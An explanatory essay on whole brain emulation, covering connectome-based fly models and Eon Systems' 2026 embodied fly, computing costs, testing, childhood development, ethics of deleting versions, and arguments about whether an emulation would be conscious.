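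The model also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, would suppress feeding except when the sugar signal was strong. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food, but experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction. Grooming provided a more independent test, because the team had used the sugar pathway to set the strength of the model's synapses. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would excite it strongly, and imaging in real flies confirmed this.

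The model misses cells that work by releasing others from inhibition, because its neurons are silent at rest and an inhibitory neuron has nothing to inhibit. It was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

Models of larger brains are much further behind. For mice, researchers have built detailed models of pieces of cortex, using algorithms to fill in much of the unmapped wiring. At human scale, a 2024 run simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), roughly 120 times slower than real time. The run showed that computers can handle a network of that size, but it did not model any particular person's brain because no human connectome exists.

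### Computing cost and speed

A model of a fly's brain fits easily on one GPU, since its 50 million synapses take up less than a gigabyte at 16 bytes each. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1–2 terabytes of memory and about 10¹⁴ operations a second. One modern GPU can calculate that fast, but the largest hold only 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take four to seven of them. The estimate of operations seems to count only the neurons, although updating synapses can take most of the computation.

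According to the 2026 online estimate, a human emulation with plasticity would need 3–5 petabytes of stored state and 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. It would cost about $40,000 an hour and run at up to about five times human speed. The storage and GPU figures are not quite consistent. Holding 3–5 petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 of these GPUs, which overlaps with the estimate only between 37,500 and 40,000.

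The estimate closes the gap by pruning synapses. It begins with 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each, or 2.7 petabytes. The extra variables needed for plasticity double this to about 5 petabytes, and storing some numbers less precisely cuts it to about 3.5, which would still need about 44,000 GPUs. The estimate then assumes that the weakest synapses can be pruned without harm. Moderate pruning leaves about 2 petabytes, which would need 25,000 GPUs, and heavy pruning leaves about 1, which would need 12,500. The central figure of 20,000 GPUs, at $2 an hour each, gives the cost of $40,000 an hour.

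Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning. Pruning is especially risky when emulating a particular person, because weak synapses may store some of that person's memories and may be the ones that later learning strengthens. Without pruning, the cost is $75,000 to $125,000 an hour. Newer GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory would cut the number of chips to between 10,000 and 17,000, though each costs more.

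| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Memory | under 1 GB, without plasticity | 1–2 TB | 3–5 PB, with plasticity and no pruning |
| GPUs needed to hold it | 1 | 4–7 (288 GB each) | 37,500–62,500 (80 GB each) |

Memory is the bottleneck only if the software avoids unnecessary computation. A detailed model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps a second, while a typical cortical neuron fires only a few times a second. Updating every synapse at every step would take more than 10¹⁹ operations a second. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it could reduce the whole model's computation by a factor of 10 to 50.

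The neurons still need updating at every step, which limits the speed. With 20,000 GPUs, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for exchanging spikes with the other machines. At ten times, it must finish within 10, which is too short for the update. Five times is therefore the limit for a cluster of that size. A larger cluster would cost more, but each GPU would handle fewer neurons, so it could run faster, up to perhaps a hundred times human speed. At that speed, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and back. All these speeds are calculated, and even five times human speed is 600 times faster than the 2024 run, which used simpler neurons.

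### The embodied fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside a flickering image of its brain. Its chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* on 8 March. He acknowledged that the model had no plasticity and couldn't form long-term memories.

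Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly worked. The company had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body with 87 joints, inside a physics simulator. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then reads a handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain: two for steering, one for walking speed, a few for grooming, and MN9 for feeding. Their activity sets the body's controllers, the body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

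The controllers could already make the body walk because their designers had trained them to imitate real flies. The brain model sets only the speed and turning direction. Eon's model has none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn such commands into leg movements in a living fly. Eon chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. It also added Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but described its activity as "decorative" because it had little effect on the simulated fly's behavior.

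*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, points out that the brain model could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom when dusty, feed when it finds sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. This objection is hard to answer because it holds even if Shiu and colleagues' model is excellent. The demonstration requires so little of the model that success is almost no evidence of the model's quality.

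*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point with an experiment that connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a fly's body. The team randomly connected the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements copied from real flies. The result walked like a fly, but the worm brain contributed nothing specific to worms or flies, and the team expects that a randomly connected network would have done as well. Eon instead used ready-made controllers and hand-picked connections, but in both set-ups, realistic walking is no evidence that the brain model is right if the components between the brain and the legs supply enough of the skill.

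An obvious control would be to shuffle the connectome. Shiu and colleagues did this with the brain model alone in 2024, and the response to sugar almost vanished. Eon's post reported no such test with the body attached. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that any random network joined to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the system was not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

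The 91 per cent almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper, in which Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of their model's predictions with experiments and found that 91 per cent agreed. The predictions included whether a given neuron responds to sugar and whether activating it makes the fly extend its proboscis. None involved a virtual body. Neither Andregg nor Eon's technical post explained how the embodied fly's behaviour had been scored. The Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates complained about this in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), and said that such a fly needed testing against real data on clearly defined measures.

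The 91 per cent figure overstates even the brain model's predictive ability. Most of the 164 predictions came from one screen, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, which is probably the source of the "95% accuracy" in Eon's launch post, quoted by Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. But only 14 types moved the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87 per cent. It is fairer to say that the model found 10 of those 14 and wrongly picked one other, which is a good result. Outside the screen, its accuracy was 84 per cent.

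Some of the anger was about the word "uploaded". Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, had told the company not to use it without very strong evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in degrees. Eon's next target is a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. That target is far more ambitious than the US scanning programme's goal for 2028.

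### Grading a model

If uploading comes in degrees, we need to define them. Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's parts on seven scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation. The last column below places Shiu and colleagues' fly model on these scales, based on its published design.

| Feature | Lowest step | Highest step | Fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | random or invented | complete, verified connectome | near the top |
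| Neurons included | a small circuit | about the whole body | whole brain |
| Cell types | one | many, perhaps including non-neurons | mainly excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | none | full, with connections growing and disappearing | none |
| Neuron model | units that don't spike | multi-compartment | point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | none | several systems with feedback | none |
| Time resolution | none, or very coarse | microseconds or faster | fast enough for spikes |

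Their minimum standard for an emulation sets a required level on these scales. The fly model has excellent wiring but is at the lowest level for plasticity and neuromodulation, so by this standard it is a simulation rather than an emulation. Attaching a body doesn't change those levels. Zanichelli and colleagues found no model of any animal that scored highly on every scale.

Four further scales measure what a model does: how complex its behaviour is, how much of an individual's personality it shows, whether it copes with situations unlike those used to build it, and how long it can keep learning. The learning scale runs from none, through seconds and days, to years, and all frozen models are at the bottom of it, however lifelike they look.

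None of these grades measures accuracy, which testers have to check separately.

### Testing a human emulation

The most direct test is to have the emulation predict recorded brain activity that its builders set aside for testing. Researchers already have standard benchmarks of this kind for small animals. In humans, electrodes reach only tiny parts of the brain, and only in patients who need them for medical reasons, so most of the emulation would go unchecked. Noise in the brain rules out an exact match, so a reasonable standard is whether the emulation's activity resembles a recording of the person about as closely as two recordings of that person resemble each other.

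Testing whether a model predicts undisturbed brain activity can't distinguish an emulation from a good simulation. Simeon and colleagues' networks predict this activity in worms without containing any of a worm's biology. Interventions reveal more, and Zanichelli and colleagues want them in any serious evaluation. Testers could stimulate the same spot in the patient's brain before death and in the emulation, or compare how a sedative affects each. A model that had only learned the usual patterns would probably go wrong under these unusual conditions. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, also wants testers to check whether small circuits inside the model produce known rhythms. In a fly emulation, they could look for the pattern of activity that tracks which way the fly is facing.

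None of this would establish that the emulation was of one particular person. Memories of events nobody else knows about would be better evidence. Before the scan, the person could write down answers to questions about such events and seal them where the builders couldn't see them. With 40 questions that each had two plausible answers, guessing would get them all right about once in a trillion attempts. People forget things, so it would be fair to compare the emulation's score with the person's own score on a second attempt weeks later. The equivalent test for flies would be to train one, scan its brain and see whether the model performs the trained behaviour without being taught. No one has done this, even with a worm.

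The digital twin that Stanford announced in November 2026 would do well on only some of these tests. It should be good at predicting further brain imaging from the same people, and it might also predict their responses to new pictures or sounds. But it would have no individual synapses for a tester to silence, and it could produce a private memory only if the imaging had captured it. These limits would be serious faults in an emulation, but they matter much less in a research tool meant to predict how a brain responds.

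Learning over months is the hardest thing to test. Scanning destroys the original brain, so testers could not compare the emulation with the original person. They could only check that it learned, forgot and changed its mind within the range of ordinary people. They would also need to watch for slow drift in mood and habits and for outright failure. A faulty emulation might be suffering during the tests. At the speed of the 2024 human-scale run, one month of experience would take ten years. At five times human speed and $40,000 an hour, six months of experience would take about five weeks and cost $35 million.

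## Starting from a personal scan, a template or a childhood in stages

The builder of an emulation has to choose whose mind to start from. The most obvious choice is a single adult, whose life the emulation would continue. The builder could instead start many separate minds from a template, either one donor's mind or a generic brain assembled from several people's scans. The builder could also model an immature brain and let it grow up.

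| Starting point | Data needed | Memories at the start | Who could consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult's scan | that person's complete wiring, and probably much of its chemistry | the adult's own | the adult, before the scan |
| One donor as a template | the same, but only once for all the copies | the donor's, in every copy | the donor, though to lives no one can foresee |
| Generic brain | statistics from several scans | nobody's | the donors, but only to the use of their data |
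| Immature brain | a newborn's wiring or rules for growing it, plus rules for all later development | few or none | only whoever acts as its parent |

### Adults and templates

Scanning an adult raises the fewest consent problems, because the emulation begins with the memories and wishes of the person who agreed to it. But the donor agrees to a kind of life that nobody has lived, and the emulation might regret that choice. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* sketches a fairly benign future in which emulations have rights that address this problem. At first, only people aged 18 or over may have copies made. Each copy gets a full explanation of its situation and a prepaid contract to keep it running until at least 100 years after the original's birth. The server's owner must also stop running any copy that asks to be stopped. This last right matters most, because it lets the emulation decide for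 itself whether to go on.

A template made from one donor takes no more data than a personal scan. Every copy would wake with the donor's memories, so thousands of people might remember the same mother and miss the same husband. Nobody knows how to remove these memories while keeping the donor's skills, since both probably depend on many of the same synapses.

The donor's mood when the snapshot is taken would also matter to an employer. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes a proposal to copy uploads while they are rested and motivated, delete each one when it tires, and start again from the same snapshot. A donor could easily agree to being copied without imagining this use. The short story "Lena" follows one such template, whose copies have no say in how people use them.

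A generic brain wouldn't burden anyone with a stranger's past, but it is harder to build than it sounds. Nearly every neuron in a worm has a counterpart in other worms, so a modeller can average two maps cell by cell. Neurons in the human cortex have no such counterparts, so a modeller would have to rely on statistics, such as how often one type of cell connects to another. These statistics leave out whatever each donor had learned. A generic adult would therefore probably have no language and would have to learn one after the best age for doing so, so it would make more sense to start such a brain young.

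### What a childhood does to a brain

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of simulating an adult's mind directly. He meant an ordinary computer program, not a copy of a real brain. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

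Infants' large-scale brain networks already have hubs and modules much like an adult's, according to earlier imaging studies cited in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan* (Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2025). *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) describes artificial networks wired according to scans of 524 newborns. The real wiring made a measurable difference compared with shuffled versions, and how early a baby was born explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in that difference. The effect depended on general features, such as how unevenly connections were spread among brain regions, so a modeller might reproduce it without copying any particular baby. However, the scans show connections only between whole regions, not between neurons.

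After birth, the brain makes many more synapses than it will keep. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, counted the spines on two kinds of neuron in preserved brains from people aged from newborn to 91. In the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control, children's neurons had two to three times as many spines per length of branch as adults' neurons, and the density didn't settle at the adult level until about age 30. Researchers had usually assumed that this decline ended in adolescence, but the main earlier study included only one brain from someone aged between 15 and 32.

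According to the leading theory, a synapse's activity helps determine whether it survives, so pruning lets experience shape the wiring. A developmental model would have to overproduce synapses and then remove the right ones. *Schizophrenia*, a review of prefrontal development, notes that the synapses lost are all excitatory. Pruning too many or too few would therefore upset the balance between excitation and inhibition. Several theories attribute schizophrenia to faulty pruning.

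Some experiences also have to come at the right age. During a critical period, experience shapes a brain circuit unusually easily, and the result is hard to change later. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that kittens with one eye sewn shut for their first few months stayed almost blind in that eye, while adult cats were not harmed in this way. A fault in an emulated infant's virtual eyes might do similar damage, even if engineers repaired it within a subjective year.

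Many axons gain a coating of myelin, a fatty insulation that makes spikes travel faster. Miller, Duka and colleagues (2012), in *Prolonged myelination in human neocortical evolution*, found that the density of insulated fibres in an infant's cortex is less than 2 per cent of the adult level. It reaches about 60 per cent in adolescence and keeps growing until about age 30. In chimpanzees, it reaches about 96 per cent by adolescence. Shiu and colleagues' fly model fixes the delay between neurons at 1.8 milliseconds, but a model of a growing human brain would have to keep shortening its delays. It would also have to shorten them in the order that brain areas mature. *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation across depth and hierarchy* reports that areas for sensation and movement mature before areas that combine information.

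Large-scale wiring takes just as long to mature. Mousley and colleagues used brain scans of 3,802 people and found that the direction of change in this wiring shifts at around ages 9, 32, 66 and 83. These ages are averages across different people, none of whom was followed for a lifetime, but they agree with the evidence from spines and myelin that an 18-year-old's brain is still maturing.

A child also needs other people and a body, though it's unclear how much of one. Turing argued that a child machine could do without legs or eyes, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education needs only two-way communication. Her case is weaker evidence than it looks, because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old and always had touch and a family.

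The evidence about carers is stronger. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned young children in Romanian institutions to move to foster care or stay where they were. By the age of four and a half, the fostered children scored about eight IQ points higher on average than those assigned to stay, and the children who had moved youngest tended to gain most. An emulated infant would probably develop badly without someone to look after it, even if its brain were wired perfectly.

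### Brains and models that grow

The worm is the only animal whose nervous system researchers have mapped at several ages. Witvliet and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical worms, ranging in age from newly hatched to adult. The overall layout stayed the same, but the number of synapses rose several-fold. Some connections strengthened and new ones appeared, often between the same pairs of neurons in different animals. The pathways from the senses and to the muscles changed a great deal, while the central decision-making circuits changed little. In older worms, signals also flowed more consistently from the senses towards the muscles.

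Many of the changes follow a pattern, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to write rules for growth. But the worms differed substantially despite having the same genes, so a template made from one worm would include that worm's peculiarities. Scanning killed each animal, and there were only one or two worms of each age, which makes it hard to separate the effects of age from individual differences. *DevoTG* (2026) describes software for analysing development that treats the eight maps as one network changing over time. The software does not emulate a growing worm.

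Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, built very simple models that grow. One, loosely based on a young fish, grew from 80 to 164 internal neurons, and the other, a more abstract ring-shaped design, from 20 to 296. Each had to turn and swim with moving stripes or find a light. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to develop a small program that calculated the strength of each connection from the positions of the two neurons. In most versions, the program also used the model's age.

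Programs evolved at only the youngest or the oldest age generally failed at other ages. Some models spun in circles, and others swam away from the light. Removing the neurons added during growth did not fix the programs evolved at the youngest age, so the movement of the existing neurons and changes in their timing must have been enough to disrupt behaviour. When the team evolved programs on three ages at once, the models often performed well across the whole age range, including at ages not used to evolve the programs.

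A modeller therefore can't turn a working adult model into a working child, or the reverse, just by changing its size. However, the models in this experiment didn't learn from experience. The program set every connection, and the model's age stayed fixed during each trial. A human emulation would need an upbringing as well as growth, and each would affect the other.

### Growing up in stages

Staged maturation is only a design, because nobody has raised an emulated brain of any species. A team would give the immature model a body and carers, run it for an agreed period of subjective time, then pause it and save a snapshot. After testing it, they would either let it continue or go back to an earlier snapshot and repeat the stage. They would have to change something first, because with the same inputs and random numbers the child would live through exactly the same months again.

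The team could do some of the tests without running the mind. The snapshot contains every variable, so they could measure synapse density, the balance of excitation and inhibition, and the delays between neurons. Comparing these with human data such as Petanjek and colleagues' might reveal a faulty pruning rule before the child had any symptoms. The comparison would not show whether the right synapses had survived, because no one can yet tell that from structure.

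To test learning, the team would have to run the child. They could check whether it walked and talked at roughly the usual ages, remembered last month and calmed down after a fright. They would detect serious failures this way, but could miss mild ones because healthy children vary so much. Testing a copy would spare the original any distress but create a second child who would also need a future.

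Faults that appear late are the hardest to catch. In Fehrman and colleagues' models, good performance at one age was poor evidence of good performance at another. Schizophrenia usually appears in the late teens or twenties. Petanjek and colleagues cite a study in which genes that guide neuron development, including some linked to schizophrenia, were most active between ages 15 and 25. An emulated child with a faulty pruning rule might therefore pass every check until age 15.

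Repeating a stage can also make the tests less reliable. Suppose a flaw in the learning rules damages every version of the child, and the test wrongly passes one damaged child in 20. If the team runs the stage up to ten times, the chance that a damaged child passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Repeating a stage helps when bad luck or a bad environment caused the failure. If several versions fail in the same way, the team should suspect the learning rules and stop.

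### What the abandoned versions are owed

Suppose a team saves a snapshot of an emulated child at age six, is unhappy with the child at nine, and restarts from the snapshot. The nine-year-old still exists, at least as a file, and has three years of memories that the restarted child will never have. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could look for improvements by making thousands or even millions of altered copies of itself, testing them over long periods, and deleting those whose alterations did harm or made no difference. He presents this as an advantage digital minds have over people. A team that used this method to raise emulated children would delete a great many of them, some merely because they were no better than before.

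The nine-year-old might reasonably object to being deleted, even if the six-year-old lives on. One could argue that deletion does little harm because the child loses only three years, like someone with amnesia after an accident, but here someone would be choosing the loss. Keeping the file would cost roughly $1 million a year at ordinary cloud storage prices and would make it possible to run the nine-year-old again. Running the child for another 80 subjective years would cost $5.6 billion at $40,000 an hour and five times human speed.

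In the Cold Takes scenario, parents must buy a long running contract for any digital child they create. If the same rule covered abandoned versions, the team would have to pay for another lifetime each time it repeated a stage. This would protect the children, but it would also give teams a reason to skip any test that might require repeating a stage. A better rule might allow a team to abandon a version only to end suffering it could not relieve any other way, so a disappointing child would have the same right to continue as a successful one.

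### The cost of an upbringing

Eighteen subjective years at five times human speed would take 3.6 years, or about 31,600 hours. At $40,000 an hour:

31,600 × $40,000 ≈ $1.26 billion

That cost comes to about $126,000 per copy when divided among 10,000 copies of the resulting adult. This is less than the $216,000 to $252,000 that Sotala cites as the average cost of raising an American child for 18 years.

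The calculation is only an illustration. At the same prices, $126,000 would run one copy for just over three hours, and running all 10,000 at once would take 200 million GPUs. The hourly cost would have to fall enormously before anyone could use so many copies, and the upbringing would then cost less too.

The figure probably also understates the cost of the first childhood. It is based on an adult's number of synapses, with the weakest already pruned to save memory. In a child, that pruning could remove synapses before experience strengthened them. If the whole brain had twice as many synapses in childhood, as the prefrontal cortex does, those years would cost roughly twice as much. Continuing to age 30, when prefrontal pruning ends, would raise the basic cost to $2.1 billion. Each subjective year that the team repeated would add $70 million.

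A child running at five times human speed would also be hard for humans to raise, because a person's ten-second sentence would last 50 seconds for the child. Slowing the child to human speed would make the upbringing take the full 18 years and cost $6.3 billion, since the computers cost the same per hour at either speed. An emulated carer could keep up, and having one throughout would bring the total to $2.5 billion. But an emulated carer would have to come from an adult's scan, so raising a child this way would still require one. AI carers could talk fast enough, but nobody knows whether a child would develop normally with them.

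Spreading the cost over 10,000 copies also makes the child a template. All the copies would remember the same childhood, and the child would not be old enough to consent to being copied until the team had spent the money. If the team respected a refusal, it could end up with one adult and a debt of more than a billion dollars.

### Childhoods in fiction

In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), software in a city of digital minds grows new citizens from "mind seeds", strings of instructions that the city's founders originally translated from human DNA. A seed contains nobody's memories. The main character grows from an experimental seed, without parents, and becomes self-aware while learning from older citizens. The city then grants it a citizen's rights. If emulations also gained rights only when they became self-aware, builders could discard failures before that point but not after it. That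 threshold seems too late for a model of a human brain, because children can suffer long before they begin to recognise themselves in mirrors, usually at around 18 months.

In the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase* (2009), a catastrophe kills most of humanity, and a company then uses fast-growing bodies and sped-up virtual reality to raise a generation of children to adulthood within a few years. Many die or go mad, and the survivors become known as the Lost. In the game's background material, the researchers also infect the children with an alien virus, so acceleration isn't the only possible cause. Still, the plan closely resembles a 3.6-year childhood at five times human speed.

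Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) comes closest to Turing's proposal. Its "digients" are digital creatures that begin with a designed genome and learn from the people who look after them. Ana, a former zookeeper, spends years raising one. She concludes that experience is "algorithmically incompressible", meaning that a digient would need 20 years to acquire the common sense people gain from 20 years in the world. Faster computers don't help, because digients left to themselves in speeded-up worlds have no people to learn from.

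Chiang's argument is more convincing about relationships than about knowledge. Language models absorb more text in months than anyone could read in a lifetime, although many people had to live and write to produce that text. The argument also applies only to the first adult. In the novella, a company wants to license copies of digients that people have already raised, and each copy would start with years of experience.

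## How an emulated mind would compare with a human one

A faithful emulation of an adult would have that adult's weaknesses. Most people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once because of how their brain circuits work. A model of those circuits would have the same limit, however much memory the computer had. The emulation would forget names, lose its temper and overestimate its chances of success about as often as the original did.

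An emulated mind would also need sleep. Lack of sleep disrupts the storage of new memories, partly by interfering with the production of proteins, and accurate learning rules would reproduce that effect. At five times human speed, the emulation would still go through eight hours of sleep, but only 96 minutes would pass in the outside world.

Moods and appetites depend on the body as well as the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, light and sound among the signals a brain model has to receive, but leave open whether it also needs a model of the whole body. Builders could easily leave out hunger, and nobody knows what someone would be like after a year without feeling it.

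An emulated mind would differ from a human one mainly because it would run on a computer. The computer could run the emulated brain faster than a living brain, and its operators could record the activity of every neuron and alter any synapse.

### Speed, cost and editing

In a 2012 survey, Sotala grouped the possible advantages of digital minds under hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and freedom from human handicaps. The survey covered both uploads and artificial intelligence designed from scratch, and many of the advantages apply better to designed minds than to uploads.

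Speed is the advantage that holds up best. Sotala calculates that a mind running only 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month each year. At five times human speed, an emulation would gain four years. But this helps only with work that consists of thinking. Sotala quotes a formula, Amdahl's law, for the gain from splitting a program between processors, and the same reasoning applies here. If a fraction f of a job runs s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

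1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

An emulated engineer running at five times human speed would finish a project only 1.9 times as fast as a human who spends 60 per cent of the project thinking and 40 per cent waiting for parts. Waiting would also slow the "speed explosion", a scenario in which fast emulated researchers design faster computers, move onto them and repeat the process, because a factory would still have to build each generation of machines.

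Emulation looks more expensive than it did in 2012, when Sotala cited the 2008 roadmap's estimate that enough computing power for an upload would cost $1 million at some point between 2019 and 2044. In 2026, $1 million rents 20,000 GPUs for 25 hours, at $40,000 an hour. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 source of that hourly figure, estimates that an emulation running at one to five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000 for the equivalent of an hour of human work, against about $200 for a senior professional. The same GPUs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper chips could close the gap with human wages, but they would make AI cheaper too. Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation might also cut the cost, though it might not preserve how the person changes over months or years.

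Sotala also estimated that a digital mind could hijack enough personal computers to run 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and a mind that needed 10¹³ operations a second, so the hijacked machines would supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The 2026 estimate for a human emulation is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, so those machines couldn't run even one. They would also be too far apart to exchange spikes 10,000 times a second.

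Extra hardware wouldn't increase an emulation's working memory. Sotala suggests that spare processors might let a digital mind follow more trains of thought at once. In an emulation, this would require adding neurons and connecting them usefully to the existing 86 billion, which nobody knows how to do.

Sotala acknowledges that nearly every advantage apart from hardware and copying depends on minds being easy to modify. Early emulations would not be easy to modify, because their builders could change any number in the model but would have copied those numbers from a brain without knowing what most of them do. One proposal in the survey is a "codic cortex", a new brain area that would perceive computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives a scene, but no one knows how to wire it.

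Cruder edits would be possible sooner. Engineers could imitate a drug by changing how every receptor of one type responds, and undo the change by loading an earlier snapshot. An upload might remove its own boredom or fatigue this way. Sotala warns that it might also escape its distress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they were alive, and might then no longer want to repair itself.

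Biases would be harder to remove. When people try to predict how much a company will grow in five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. No one has found a group of synapses that holds this habit, so no one could delete it. Running faster might help an emulation a little by giving it more time to check its first answer before a deadline.

Emulations of different people couldn't transfer skills directly to one another, because their cortical neurons don't match one to one, so they would have to teach each other. Copies of one person start with matching neurons, which makes direct transfer more plausible.

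Inspection would mainly benefit neuroscientists. They could record every neuron for a subjective year, silence any of them, and see which synapses changed when the emulation learned a name. They might not be able to read the name from those synapses, since fewer than half of the neuroscientists surveyed thought anyone could read a memory from a static map even in principle. The emulation wouldn't know any more about its own neurons than other people know about theirs, unless someone showed it the recordings.

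The same access would also put the emulation in danger. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks readers to imagine a child with an implant that lets one other person change the child's personality or kill the child by pressing a button. He thinks an emulated adult would be about as dependent on others as a very small child, possibly for its whole existence. In his view, whether creating such a mind is acceptable depends largely on how trustworthy the people with power over it are and on the institutions that restrain them.

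### Slightly wrong learning rules

All of this assumes a faithful emulation. The first ones may well have slightly wrong learning rules, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the likely result to long-term drug use. The emulation would be recognisably the same person, but with altered moods, learning and personality, and it might also be "effectively drunk or insane".

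Small chemical changes can have large effects on people. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion. A difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, may affect thinking, although the evidence is mixed. By contrast, patients who lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. The 2026 estimate therefore treats the rules for spiking as fairly robust and the rules for learning as delicate.

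That contrast is too simple. Errors in the spiking rules might matter too, since alcohol changes behaviour within minutes, before it could do much to the brain's wiring. Another difference is that surgery removes one region and leaves the others working normally, whereas a wrong rule would affect every neuron of a given type.

Even a tiny error in a learning rule can matter, because it accumulates. Suppose a faulty rule makes a group of synapses 0.1 per cent stronger each day than they should be. If nothing corrects this, after a subjective year they will be too strong by a factor of

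1.001³⁶⁵ ≈ 1.44

Real neurons counteract some of this drift by strengthening or weakening all their synapses together, so the outcome would also depend on whether the model included that mechanism. Fixing the rule later would not restore the synapses, so the operators would have to go back to an earlier snapshot, and the emulation would lose everything it had learned since.

Some errors could push the emulation into states that no living brain can enter. Psychiatrists would then have no similar patients to learn from.

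### The functionalist case for consciousness

Even an emulation that perfectly reproduced a person's behavior might feel nothing. It might wince and ask for aspirin without being in pain. Philosophers call the capacity to have experiences, such as pain, "phenomenal consciousness".

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. On this view, pain is the state that injury normally causes and that leads to distress, learning and attempts to escape. A faithful emulation would contain a state with the same causes and effects, so it would feel pain.

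Chomanski quotes a short argument by Tyler Bancroft that starts from neuroscience instead. Bancroft argues that the brain produces consciousness, that brain cells do its information processing, and that those cells obey physical laws a computer can calculate as precisely as anyone likes. He concludes only that people must consider the possibility of a conscious simulation. His premises support nothing stronger, because they don't establish whether calculating a brain's activity is enough to produce conscious experience.

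### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in the 1990s with a version of Moravec's story about the robot surgeon. His argument starts by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show.

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a conscious woman's brain, organised in exactly the same way, would have no experiences.
2. Replace one of her neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so her behaviour doesn't change.
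3. Repeat this until no neurons are left. She behaves normally throughout, but by the end, according to the assumption, she feels nothing.
4. Her experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron out of 86 billion ended all of it, which is very hard to believe.
5. If it faded, at some stage she saw dull pink where she used to see bright red. She still said and believed that she saw bright red, because her brain's organisation was the same. She was alert and rational, yet completely wrong about her own experience.
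6. Both outcomes are so implausible that we should reject the assumption. The silicon duplicate would be conscious.

Chalmers thinks the laws of nature link experience to function, so that the right organisation always comes with the experience, but he doesn't think experience is merely a matter of function. Arnold Zuboff argues along similar lines in *What Is a Mind?* that a piece of brain can contribute to experience only through its effects on the rest of the system, because only those effects shape what the person says and does.

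Step 5 is open to challenge. Some people who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers would answer that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while the woman's is intact. But "intact" here means only that the chips pass on the right signals. If forming a belief also depends only on signals, her beliefs would stay the same even if her experience changed.

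Step 2 assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to distant cells, and they respond to hormones and local changes in blood chemistry, so an adequate replacement might have to be very similar to a living cell.

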